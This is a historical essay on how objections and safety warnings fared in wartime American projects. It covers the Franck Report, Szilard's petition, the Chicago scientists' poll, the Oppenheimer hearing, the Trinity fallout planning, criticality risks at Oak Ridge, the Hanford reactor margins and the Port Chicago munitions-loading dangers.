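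In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) based their case on what would follow the war. They argued that the basic physics was common knowledge, so other countries could overcome America's current lead in three or four years and draw level in eight or ten. American industry and population were concentrated in a few large cities, which made the country an unusually good target. Its only real protection was an international agreement, and other governments would hardly trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and then used it without warning. They therefore proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. They accepted that the United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

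The scientists also considered what would follow if no agreement was possible. They expected an arms race to begin the morning after the first bomb went off. They therefore thought the United States should delay that explosion as long as possible and build up its stockpile while other countries were still guessing whether a bomb would work. This reverses the usual race argument, because fear of a rival becomes a reason to wait.

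Franck and colleagues anticipated the objection that scientists who had started the project could hardly refuse to use its product. They replied that "the compelling reason for creating this weapon with such speed" had been fear of Germany. An army censor inked out the next sentence. Where the scientists had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket bomb, he changed the figure to a "thousand". He also softened their plea not to leave the decision to "military tacticians alone".

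Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Stimson falsely told Franck that the secretary was out of town, and Franck had to give the report to an assistant. Compton attached a note complaining that the scientists had ignored the lives that the bomb would save, but they had written that "the saving of American lives" might be outweighed by the loss of trust abroad.

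It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report, but a panel of four physicists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, did answer its main proposal. On 16 June they advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war, which was possibly a good reason to reject the proposal. Franck's committee had been blocked at Stimson's office rather than simply ignored, but the scientists in Chicago could not tell the difference because they heard nothing back. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted most of the report, remembered feeling "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall".

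### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, had drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 urging work on atomic energy. In the spring of 1945 he took his worries about a nuclear arms race to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. He then wrote *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), which called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities". Two weeks later he wrote a milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), to attract more support.

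| Version | Request | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July, Chicago | Do not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war | 59 |
| 13 July | Much the same as the others | 18 |
| 17 July, Chicago | Do not use them unless Japan has seen detailed surrender terms and refused them | 70 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Describe and demonstrate the bomb first, and give Japan time to consider surrender | At least 67 |

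The counts for 13 July and Oak Ridge come from *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* by Gest, a microbiologist who had signed a petition at Oak Ridge as a young man and later went through the archive file. He counted 67 names on the final Chicago version, but the published list has 70. Other accounts give 88 signatures for Oak Ridge, a number Gest could not confirm.

Szilard thought his petition was unlikely to change events. In the letter he sent with the first version, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues at other sites that going on record mattered "however small the chance" of success. He pointed out that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, although protest would have put their lives and liberty at risk, while the scientists risked only the displeasure of some officials. In terms of the speaking-up rule,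 he was asking people to act despite a very low p because their C was also low and silence would weigh on their conscience.

The physicist Eugene Wigner brought the petition to Oak Ridge, where the project made uranium and did research on plutonium. Signatures came in quickly until the military authorities stopped it from circulating. They argued that anyone who read it could infer that a usable bomb existed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). That was true, but everyone in a position to sign already knew about the bomb.

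Szilard's petition never circulated at Los Alamos. He had asked the physicist Edward Teller to collect signatures there, and Teller consulted Oppenheimer. Many years later Teller said that Oppenheimer had "talked me out of it" by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in politics, and that he was ashamed of having listened. But in his letter at the time, *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*, Teller (1945) wrote that he had thought about Szilard's objections and was not convinced. He argued that no agreement would outlaw a single weapon and that the public had to learn the facts, for which "actual combat use might even be the best thing." He did not mention Oppenheimer. The army censored mail from Los Alamos, so he may not have written freely, but the letter is better evidence than the recollection. Both accounts may be true, because Teller's argument that building the bomb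 gave scientists no special right to decide its use resembles the advice he later attributed to Oppenheimer.

Meanwhile, Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard. On 4 July, the date on Szilard's covering letter, he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had talked about when the two met in Washington in 1943. If Szilard had given away secrets, Groves could have had him charged with espionage. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness", and that Szilard had even refused to discuss a point arising from earlier work at Oxford. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) contains the correspondence, with Cherwell listed under his family name, Lindemann. Groves had disliked Szilard for years, and the petition may have given him a new reason to act against him.

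Under pressure from colleagues, Szilard agreed to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy for the project's plants. On 25 July Nichols sent it to Groves and recommended forwarding it to the president. He thought this would help to "control the individual activities of the various scientists" and keep them to proper channels. Groves held it for a week. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, and an assistant put it in a secret file. Truman was still in Europe for the Potsdam conference, but by Gest's account Stimson had been back since 30 July.

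In May 1946, the Interim Committee's secretary explained why the petition had not been sent on. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the scientists had been given an adequate opportunity to express their views through the panel of four physicists, so sending it on would have served "no useful purpose".

After the war Szilard tried to publish the petition, and Groves had it classified as secret again. In a letter to Szilard, an officer guessed that Groves did so because readers might conclude that "there must have been some dissension in the project" and that the dissension had slowed the work. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

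It is less clear whether the signers suffered for signing. Two lists in the same archive file sort them into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. The museum reports that few signers continued working on weapons, but some no longer wanted to, and wartime laboratories shed staff in peacetime anyway. The lists show that someone kept track of the signers, but not that anyone lost a job for signing.

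### One poll, four summaries

Compton also asked Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the Chicago laboratory, to find out what the staff thought. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) describes how section chiefs showed the questions to people one at a time, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled took part.

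| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing a prompt surrender at minimum cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
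| 4. Make a public experimental demonstration but withhold military use | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the new weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The poll results can be added up in several ways, each arithmetically correct. Nichols combined options 1 and 2 and wrote in his memoirs that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. Options 2 and 3 give 72 percent for a demonstration and a chance to surrender, as *U.S. News and World Report* presented the poll in 1960. Options 1, 2 and 3 give 87 percent for some sort of military use, a figure that *Unexpected Opposition*, another page of the Atomic Archive, calls a manipulation. Options 2, 3 and 4 give 83 percent for a demonstration of some kind.

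All four sums include option 2 because its wording is ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" might mean a bomb on a naval base full of sailors or a bomb over an empty bay, so voters with different things in mind could have chosen the same option. The poll does establish that only 15 percent chose the option with no warning or demonstration, and only 13 percent chose to rule out military use. Nichols told Groves that the scientists' papers "generally support the present plans", but a reader of the full table would not have drawn that conclusion.

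The poll also allows a rough comparison between private opinion and public commitment. In the poll, 127 of 150 people did not choose the option closest to what the government was about to do, but only 70 signed the petition. Signers had to endorse a specific demand, that the government first publish its surrender terms. No option in the poll mentioned terms, so it would be wrong to call the difference self-censorship.

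### Was it the end of the German threat?

The timing fits the claim that the threat had suppressed dissent. The signers of the final petition wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States and, because Germany's defeat had averted this danger, now felt "impelled to say what follows". Smith (1976), in *Case study*, also describes a shift in Chicago from military necessity to ethics as Germany's defeat drew near.

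But that sentence in the petition could mean either that the threat silenced an objection the scientists already had or that it gave them a good reason not to have one. Someone who believed in 1943 that only an American bomb could deter a German one was not hiding an objection to building it. The second reading fits the documents better. Szilard, Franck and Rotblat all described the German danger as a justification for the work, and only Rotblat described carrying on for months against his own inclination.

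Other things changed in Chicago too. By 1945 its scientists had solved their main technical problems and had time to think about the postwar world, while Los Alamos, as Byers puts it, was in "a race against the clock" to assemble the bombs. Richard Feynman, who worked there, said ruefully near the end of his life that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined. Compton's briefing had also told the Chicago staff that they could write to a committee, which must have raised their estimate of p. And the bomb was nearly ready, so the question of using it was more urgent than in 1943. But John Simpson, a young physicist in Chicago, recalled that colleagues had already been debating the social consequences since 1944, and they held seminars despite army orders to meet only in twos and threes.

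The difference between the two sites is the most useful evidence here. They had the same commander and similar secrecy rules, and the German threat ended for both at the same time. If that threat had been the main restraint, scientists at Los Alamos should have objected too. They mostly didn't, which suggests that the pressure to finish their work mattered more than the enemy that had originally justified it. This is still weak evidence, because nobody at Los Alamos had the chance to sign the petition. The chemist Lilli Hornig heard about it there and thought it was a good idea, though she believed the military had already made its decision. Many others there may have felt the same way.

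Japan replaced Germany as the reason for urgency. In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* justified the bomb as a way of "winning the present war more quickly with a saving in American lives". According to Byers, it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb, so there was no longer a race in the strict sense. Delay still looked harmful because soldiers were dying, so D in the speaking-up rule stayed high. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a rival drops out of a race while the war continues. It can't show how the scientists would have behaved in peacetime.

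Officials argued on the merits that the bomb would save lives. To stop the petition, they relied on secrecy at Oak Ridge and on authority in Washington, where the matter was already settled and scientists had their own channel. These reasons also suggest that the race was not why they stopped it. Rank also made a difference. Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the navy, objected to using the bomb without warning and obtained an interview with Truman. The president assured Bard that he had thought carefully about the invasion that the bomb was supposed to make unnecessary. Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough, so the petition would probably not have changed his mind had he read it.

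### Objections to use and objections about safety

Almost none of these objections were about safety in the strict sense. Rotblat came to object to the project's purpose, and the 3 July petition was a moral protest against destroying cities, so no technical fix would have answered either objection. Franck's committee came closer to a safety objection. It accepted the bomb but warned that one way of introducing it would cause an unintended disaster, an arms race that left American cities exposed. But this was still a judgement about diplomacy, and a general could reasonably think himself as qualified as a chemist to make it.

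This limits what the episode can show about an engineer who wants the bomb but thinks the storeroom may blow up. Officials might have welcomed that engineer's warning, because a fire would have delayed the bomb, or they might have treated any bad news as disloyalty. The German surrender is also a poor test for objections to using the bomb, because it changed how strong those objections were as well as how safe it was to make them. It didn't change whether a storeroom was dangerous, so warnings about radiation and fallout inside the project are a cleaner test.

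A safety warning about a reactor would have had to pass through the same controls as the scientists' objections. Army officers could stop a document from circulating by calling it a security risk, whatever it was about. The official channel from Chicago to the president ran through the man whose schedule the objections threatened, and he could delay them without refusing them.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

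Oppenheimer had kept the petition out of Los Alamos on the ground that scientists should leave such decisions to others, but after the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the Manhattan Project. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work, worried about diverting effort from ordinary atomic bombs, and thought that a weapon with no upper limit on its power would be a weapon of genocide. Truman rejected the advice and ordered the work to proceed in January 1950.

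In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, the officer who had forwarded Szilard's petition, sent the letter of charges. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist friends and relatives before and during the war, and the false story he had told security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviets. But Nichols also charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb and continuing to oppose it after the president's decision.

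A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Groves had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943, against the advice of his own security officers, because the project needed him. He testified that, as he read the current law, he would not clear him now. In 1946 Groves had told the commission that he had knowingly cleared several people of doubtful loyalty in the national interest. The wartime race had in effect led him to protect people he could not replace.

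All three board members found Oppenheimer loyal, but they voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing and thought the programme would have started sooner with his enthusiastic support. In June the commission upheld the result four to one, a day before the clearance was due to expire. Its majority cited his associations and defects of character, and expressly denied that his opinions about the hydrogen bomb had counted against him.

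The denial is hard to accept in full, given the charges and the board's reasoning. But opposition to the bomb cannot have been enough on its own for Oppenheimer to lose his clearance, because Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who had sat on the same committee, condemned the weapon in even stronger moral terms and kept theirs. Rabi had even succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman. Unlike them, Oppenheimer had a past that left him vulnerable and a powerful enemy in Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman. As with Rotblat's trips to Santa Fe, an old breach of the security rules gave officials something to use against Oppenheimer once he had become unwelcome for other reasons.

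In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the commission's decision. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had cared less about protecting secrets than about discrediting him in the public debate over nuclear weapons.

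## Radiation and accident warnings inside the Manhattan Project

The doctors and physicists who warned about radiation on the Manhattan Project wanted the bomb to work, but without killing factory workers or contaminating ranches. They all answered to General Groves during the same war, yet some of their warnings changed the design of a plant, while others led only to a plan for cleaning up afterwards.

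### The fallout forecast

Los Alamos held the Trinity test of its plutonium bomb in the desert of southern New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge, had looked for a site far from settlements. His official account, *Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976), places the nearest home to the north or west at least 12 miles away and the nearest towns 27 to 30 miles away. That was far enough to protect ranchers' windows from the blast, but not necessarily to protect people from fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion lifts into the air and the wind carries off. According to OSTI's *Safety and the Trinity Test*, an Energy Department history, planners worried little about fallout until the test drew near.

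Two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned in a memorandum of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust from the test would fall on nearby towns and force their evacuation (National Security Archive, 2024). They estimated that a person in the area could receive about 22 roentgens (the unit of radiation exposure at the time) in the hours after the explosion. The official limit was 0.1 roentgens a day. They proposed covering the ground at the test site with crushed rock, concrete slurry and oil to keep the dust down.

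Hirschfelder later recalled that very few people believed them. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that no community would receive a serious dose and that, in his opinion, nobody outside the controlled area would be "measurably exposed" (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). The medical staff planned for an evacuation anyway. Captain James Nolan, a doctor, drew up the plan on the premise that nobody should get more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. The figure had little scientific basis. Nobody knew how much radiation a person could stand, so Nolan had asked the scientists what limit they wanted.

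In late June Nolan took the plan to Oak Ridge, where Groves was visiting. He showed it to Colonel Nichols and then sat for hours in a waiting room. When Groves finally read it, he asked, "What's the matter with you, are you a Hearst propagandist?" William Randolph Hearst's newspapers were famous for sensational stories, and Groves feared that sending trucks and military police into the towns would put the test in the news.

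The remark comes from the journalist Lansing Lamont's notes from an interview with Nolan years later, which the National Security Archive has also published. Nobody else seems to have recorded the conversation, so the exact words are uncertain. Nolan told Lamont that Groves "was thinking only of the security aspect", though he added that this made Groves a great soldier. Nolan suffered no visible harm from Groves's temper, and within weeks the army trusted him to escort uranium for the Hiroshima bomb to the Pacific.

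A few days after the meeting, Nolan and his superior, Louis Hempelmann, wrote back to Hirschfelder and Magee. They thought serious harm in the towns was less likely than the two scientists did, but still possible. Historians disagree about whether the doctors played down the danger. The National Security Archive suggests that their superiors' attitude may have pushed them towards a middle position. If so, they partly censored themselves, but they might also have honestly doubted an untested forecast.

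### What Groves granted

Colonel Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, finally persuaded Groves that evacuation plans were necessary. Groves also feared being held legally responsible if things went wrong, so army intelligence agents mapped everyone living within 40 miles of the site.

The doctors obtained many safety precautions. Pairs of monitors would drive set routes with radiation meters, and those near the towns of Carrizozo and Socorro would report every half-hour. A detachment of 144 soldiers would wait near the hamlet of Bingham with 140 vehicles and enough supplies to keep 450 people for two days. The physicist Joseph Hoffman, who led the monitors outside the site, had the authority to order an evacuation, and the doctors gave him a radiation threshold for doing so.

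The threshold for evacuation was high, however. On 10 July Oppenheimer approved a recommendation to evacuate people if their total dose would reach 60 to 100 roentgens. Four days later Warren, Hempelmann and a third doctor set a ceiling of 75 roentgens over two weeks and a peak limit of 15 roentgens per hour. The table compares these thresholds with the predicted and estimated doses, but only roughly, because the figures cover different lengths of time.

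| Quantity | Roentgens |
|---|---|
| Official limit for one day | 0.1 |
| The same limit added up over two weeks | 1.4 |
| Nolan's limit for one exposure | 5 |
| Hirschfelder and Magee's forecast for the first hours | About 22 |
| Hempelmann's later estimate for the Ratliff family, over two weeks | 47 |
| Total dose that would call for evacuation | 60 to 100 |
| Ceiling over two weeks, set on 14 July | 75 |

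The ceiling was more than fifty times what the official limit would have allowed over the same two weeks. The thresholds also covered only radiation from outside the body, not from dust that people might breathe or swallow.

The doctors got their monitors because Groves feared lawsuits, and the project would need measurements if a rancher sued. At the request of the claims officer, Hempelmann told the monitors to keep signed notes in their own handwriting, and Hoffman learned that he would be the chief witness. These records of the dose could help the project in court even if they did nothing to protect the rancher. But Groves's fear of publicity ruled out the easiest precaution, telling people to stay indoors and cover their drinking water. Planners set the explosion for 4 a.m., when most residents would be asleep, and prepared a press release blaming any evacuation on gas shells in an exploding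 ammunition dump. The Centers for Disease Control concluded in 2010 that nobody had warned residents beforehand or told them of the hazards afterwards (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019).

The date of the test was not open to discussion either. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know whether the bomb worked, so he ordered the test for 16 July. It rained that night, and rain could bring concentrated fallout down on people below. Groves and Oppenheimer delayed the test by 90 minutes to let the storm pass, even though more people would then be awake to see the flash, but they did not postpone it to the next day. Carr describes this as sacrificing security for safety and for the demands of international politics.

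### The family that was not on the map

The explosion was equivalent to about 21,000 tons of TNT, roughly five times the yield Bainbridge's planners had thought most likely. The cloud dropped dust over a strip about 100 miles long and 30 miles wide. At 8:30 a.m. Magee, now working as a monitor, measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon 20 miles from the explosion. Half an hour later Hoffman measured 15 near Bingham. Both readings reached the evacuation limit, but Hoffman ordered no evacuation because he believed the areas with high readings were uninhabited.

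The army's survey had missed a couple named Ratliff and their young grandson, who lived about a mile from the canyon. Two doctors found the family the next day and decided "temporarily" against moving them, because the radiation at the house was relatively low. Rain had probably washed fallout into their drinking water. Mr Ratliff later said the ground and fence posts had looked frosted for several days. The survey had missed other ranch families too, and nobody monitored the mountain town of Ruidoso, where fallout reached a girls' summer camp.

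Warren reported to Groves that no house his staff had investigated received a dangerous amount, though he called the dust "potentially a very serious hazard" over a wide area. He was blunter in a private letter to Nolan, writing that if the wind had been steady, as planned, "we would have had a high mortality". Warren told Groves that any similar test should have at least 150 miles of unpopulated land around it. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission began exploding bombs above ground in Nevada, about 65 miles from Las Vegas.

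Project staff visited the Ratliffs several times in the autumn after the bombing of Hiroshima and took samples of their water, but apparently never mentioned a possible risk to their health. Secrecy could not explain this silence, because the test was no longer secret after the bombing. Staff may have kept quiet for fear of lawsuits, since a warning would have been an admission. Hempelmann said years later that a few people had probably been overexposed but could not prove it, "so we just assumed we got away with it."

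Scientists still cannot say exactly how many people the fallout harmed, because nobody kept track of the population. In *Projected Cancer Risks to Residents of New Mexico from Exposure to Trinity*, Cahoon, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated the number of extra cancers by combining reconstructed doses for the 581,489 people living in the state in 1945 with risk figures drawn mainly from Japanese survivors of the atomic bombs. Their 90 percent ranges for 1945 to 2034 are 80 to 530 extra thyroid cancers, 210 to 460 other solid cancers and up to 10 leukaemias. Without the test, the same people would have had about 183,000 solid cancers (leaving out thyroid and most skin cancers), so most cancers among them are unrelated to Trinity. In the five worst-hit counties, though, the fallout may account for 17 to 58 percent of thyroid cancers. Some of the doses are based on what elderly residents remembered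 about their diet in the 1940s.

The fallout also travelled well beyond where the monitors went. In *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests*, Philippe, Alzner and colleagues (2026) used weather records to model its path and found that some reached 46 states within ten days. They calculated how much radioactivity landed, which does not by itself show how much harm it did.

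Hoffman never had to testify in the lawsuits that Groves feared. In 1990 Congress set up a compensation scheme as an alternative to litigation, but it left out New Mexicans who had lived downwind of Trinity until a 2025 law added them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026), people now qualify for $100,000 if they lived anywhere in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers. The scheme closes at the end of 2027. One New Mexican told KRWG (2026), a local broadcaster, that her payment arrived within 38 days. The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had approved over 14,000 claims since July 2025, including claims from other states and from groups such as uranium workers. Claimants do not have to show that fallout caused their cancer,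 so the number of awards is not a count of Trinity's victims.

### Oak Ridge and the green water

Unlike the people who argued over what to do about the hazard at Trinity, most of those handling the dangerous material at Oak Ridge did not know there was a hazard. Groves wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that each person should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He thought this made the project more efficient as well as more secure. The rule works only if the person deciding what workers need to know understands the dangers of their jobs.

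The best-known account of what went wrong is Richard Feynman's lecture *Los Alamos from Below* (1975). The Oak Ridge plants were separating uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from ordinary uranium. Senior staff knew what they were separating but not how a bomb worked, and the workers under them knew neither. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting because he thought the plant would never measure its product correctly without help from Los Alamos. He saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was enriched. They saw no reason not to, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

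According to Feynman, army officers had considered the danger and dismissed it. They knew roughly how much uranium metal a bomb needed and were sure that the plant would never have that much in one place. They did not know that far less is needed in water. In a chain reaction, neutrons split uranium nuclei, which release more neutrons. Water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones. A bare sphere of highly enriched metal needs roughly 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, while less than one kilogram can be enough in water. Such a reaction could give everyone nearby a fatal dose of radiation, though it would not cause a nuclear explosion like Trinity.

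Oppenheimer had Segrè go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman worked on dry powder in boxes. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to keep the boxes further apart.

An officer objected to Feynman telling the staff the reasons for the safety rules. Oppenheimer had expected trouble and had told Feynman to say, if it arose, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the safety of the plant unless its conditions were met. Feynman told the officer in charge that people could not follow the rules without understanding how they worked, then repeated Oppenheimer's statement. The officer thought for a few minutes and agreed.

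Feynman loved a good story and told this one thirty years later, so the dialogue may not be exact. The physics is sound, and it explains why a channel for dissent would not have been enough at Oak Ridge, where no worker knew that the green water was dangerous. Segrè found the hazard by accident, on a visit he had justified by the need for accurate measurements, and he might not have gone if the measurements had been good.

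### The spare channels at Hanford

DuPont, the chemical company that built the project's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, objected to a design on much vaguer grounds. Physicists in Chicago had designed the reactors with about 1,500 channels for uranium fuel. DuPont's engineers were used to chemical plants that did not run as designed, so they increased the number of channels to 2,004 to leave room for more fuel if the calculations proved wrong. Some of the physicists thought the company's caution was taking time they could not spare in a race with Germany.

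The first reactor started up in late September 1944. Its power began to fall within hours, and by the next evening the reaction had stopped. Then it slowly restarted. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, and Enrico Fermi traced the trouble to xenon-135, a gas that forms in a running reactor and strongly absorbs neutrons. Half of it decays in about nine hours, so the reactor recovered when left alone. DuPont had built more than the 1,500 fuel channels originally planned, and with fuel in the extra channels, the reactor produced enough neutrons to run despite the xenon. If DuPont had kept to 1,500, the project would probably have had to rebuild its reactors or run them at much lower power, and the plutonium for Trinity and Nagasaki would have come later.

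DuPont's engineers had not predicted xenon poisoning. They had insisted on a margin for unforeseen problems, which is harder to defend to people in a hurry than a margin for a known one. They were protecting output rather than safety, so this was not strictly safety dissent. It still shows that Groves's project accepted some calls for caution, even though fear of a German bomb was still strong when DuPont enlarged the design.

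### Why some warnings worked

An accident at Oak Ridge could have killed workers, but it would also have stopped the supply of uranium. A failed reactor at Hanford would have delayed the plutonium. In the speaking-up rule, L and D were then the same kind of quantity, so a manager could weigh a few weeks of extra work now against months of lost production later. The race made such warnings more persuasive because it made a breakdown more damaging. Fallout on a ranch, by contrast, would not delay the bomb. The project took it into account only because it could lead to lawsuits and press coverage, so Groves had measurements taken in case of lawsuits and kept quiet to avoid the coverage. Packer's work on loyal dissenters would lead one to expect this, since loyalty to a project gives its members little reason to speak up for outsiders.

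Three episodes can't establish this, and there are other differences between them. The Oak Ridge danger followed from a calculation that any physicist could check, while the fallout forecast depended on the wind and the strength of the bomb, and Oppenheimer doubted it. Power also mattered. DuPont controlled the construction of the reactors and Feynman had Oppenheimer behind him, but Nolan was a captain, and Groves listened only when a colonel took up the case. Some remedies were also harder to carry out than others. Moving boxes apart is easy, whereas nobody could have moved the Trinity site in the three weeks after Nolan saw Groves. A public warning would have cost little, but it would have broken the secrecy the project depended on.

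The doctors did not gain influence when the war ended, which suggests that the war was not the main reason they had been brushed aside. In the autumn of 1945, scientists took their wives, and sometimes their children, to see the Trinity crater, where some spots had still given off 7 roentgens an hour in September. Hempelmann asked that nobody enter except for scientific purposes, but the visits went on. In December another doctor asked that all requests go through the Health Group, and Carr concludes that the group "possessed no real authority".

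Even scientists who understood the danger did not always respect it. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin had monitored radiation while the Trinity bomb was being assembled, and both died after chain reactions in experiments they were doing by hand. Daghlian's accident came a week after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's nine months later. Fermi had reportedly warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept working that way.

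## Safety objections in munitions loading and uranium mining

Most of the warnings inside the Manhattan Project came from doctors and physicists, whom General Groves could not easily replace. The people in most danger at Port Chicago, a Navy ammunition base in California, were young Black sailors whose officers had a low opinion of them. In uranium mining in the American Southwest, they were the miners, many of them Navajo, who did not know what they were breathing. Both kinds of work met a real military need, and the officials in charge of each had heard that it was unsafe.

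### Speed contests at Port Chicago

Port Chicago opened in December 1942, a year after the attack on Pearl Harbor, to ship ammunition to American forces in the Pacific. Black enlisted men did all the loading by hand, under white officers. *The Port Chicago disaster and its aftermath* (Allen, 1983) uses the transcript of the Navy's court of inquiry and interviews with nine survivors to reconstruct how the men worked.

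The sailors had learned nothing about ammunition in basic training. One told Allen that he became a winch operator, hoisting loads between the pier and the ship, when he took over for a man who fell ill. Many of the officers had never handled explosives either. Captain Merrill Kinne, who took charge of the base in April 1944, kept the safety regulations out of the barracks because he did not believe the men could understand them, though copies hung on the pier. Allen concluded from the testimony that the men had heard only two formal safety lectures since the base opened. The court, however, reported in the Navy Department Library's *Finding of Facts, Opinion and Recommendations* that officers lectured one division every day.

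Captain Nelson Goss, Kinne's superior at the nearby Mare Island depot, wanted the untrained crews at Port Chicago to load ten tons an hour through each of a ship's hatches. Most division officers thought this target was too high. The crews averaged 8.2 tons in the months before the explosion. Professional civilian dockworkers at Mare Island averaged 8.7, which was still well short of Goss's target; he wanted 15 percent more.

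Kinne posted each division's tonnage on a blackboard, an idea he took from the Navy's gunnery contests. Officers rewarded fast divisions with free films and threatened the men with loss of leave. One survivor in Allen's account remembered officers betting on their own divisions. Haley (2024) adds in *Second-Class Citizens Fighting in a First-Class War* that the sailors knew about the bets and changed their pace if a senior officer appeared. A junior officer admitted to the court that men tended to be "a little rough in order to be a little quicker".

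### Warnings before the explosion

Joseph Small, a winch operator, told Allen that he had warned every officer he could reach that the place would blow up one day. A lieutenant showed him a diagram of a bomb and said that it could not explode without its detonator. This was a poor reason, because some of the incendiary bombs that crews were loading on the night of the explosion had their activating mechanisms installed. The lieutenant always ended their arguments by remarking that if the place did blow up, Small would never know. Another sailor, Freddie Meeks, asked his lieutenant about bombs that banged together as they rolled down a ramp, and the lieutenant said only "Don't worry", according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Port Chicago Disaster, 17 July 1944*.

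Most of the men stopped worrying, a process Allen calls discounting. Newcomers were frightened, but they heard veterans joke about the danger and saw minor accidents come to nothing. Once, a shell began to hiss and squirt red liquid in a ship's hold, and several men broke their legs trying to get out. The liquid was a harmless dye that helped gunners see where their shells landed, and others laughed at the men who had run. In the speaking-up rule, discounting lowers L, the loss a sailor thinks his objection could avert. Discounting differs from self-censorship because a man who has talked himself out of a worry has no objection to withhold.

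The war seems to have had little to do with this silence. Allen found attitudes to the war that ranged from patriotism to indifference. One sailor told him that he cared about the war only from the moment "a bomb came out of a boxcar" until he had set it down in the ship.

Outsiders also warned of the danger. Weeks before the explosion, the longshoremen's union reportedly told the Navy that untrained crews would cause a disaster, and offered to send experienced men to teach them. Allen's source is a 1945 pamphlet from the legal arm of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, published as part of a campaign to free the convicted sailors. The claim may be true, but a warning from the Coast Guard and the port authorities is better documented, because Goss described it under questioning.

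A Coast Guard team was supposed to watch crews load explosives, and it could stop the work until the crews corrected an unsafe practice. The team answered to the Captain of the Port, who had no tonnage target to meet, but the commander of a naval station could decline its supervision in writing. Goss let a team in as an experiment in October 1943. Its members objected to the way crews rolled bombs and dropped them short distances into place, but the base's officers thought their alternatives were ridiculous. Goss complained that the team divided the command and confused the men.

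The Captain of the Port soon withdrew the Coast Guard team because conditions were so bad that he would not take responsibility for them. The Port Director, who arranged the ships, told Goss that unless he was careful "something's going to happen, and you'll be held responsible for it." Goss replied that he already knew about the conditions and needed experienced officers. Goss declined the Coast Guard team in writing, and no such team was on the pier in July 1944.

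### The refusal and the mutiny trial

On the night of 17 July, the cargo ship *E. A. Bryan* blew up at the pier with about 4,600 tons of munitions on board, killing 320 people, nearly two-thirds of them Black sailors, and injuring about 390. Nobody who saw how the explosion began survived. In the Navy Department Library's *Opinion*, the court named an unusually sensitive bomb as the most probable cause and rough handling as the next most probable. It found nobody at fault and concluded that posting the tonnage had not made loading more dangerous, yet it recommended that loading explosives never again be a competition.

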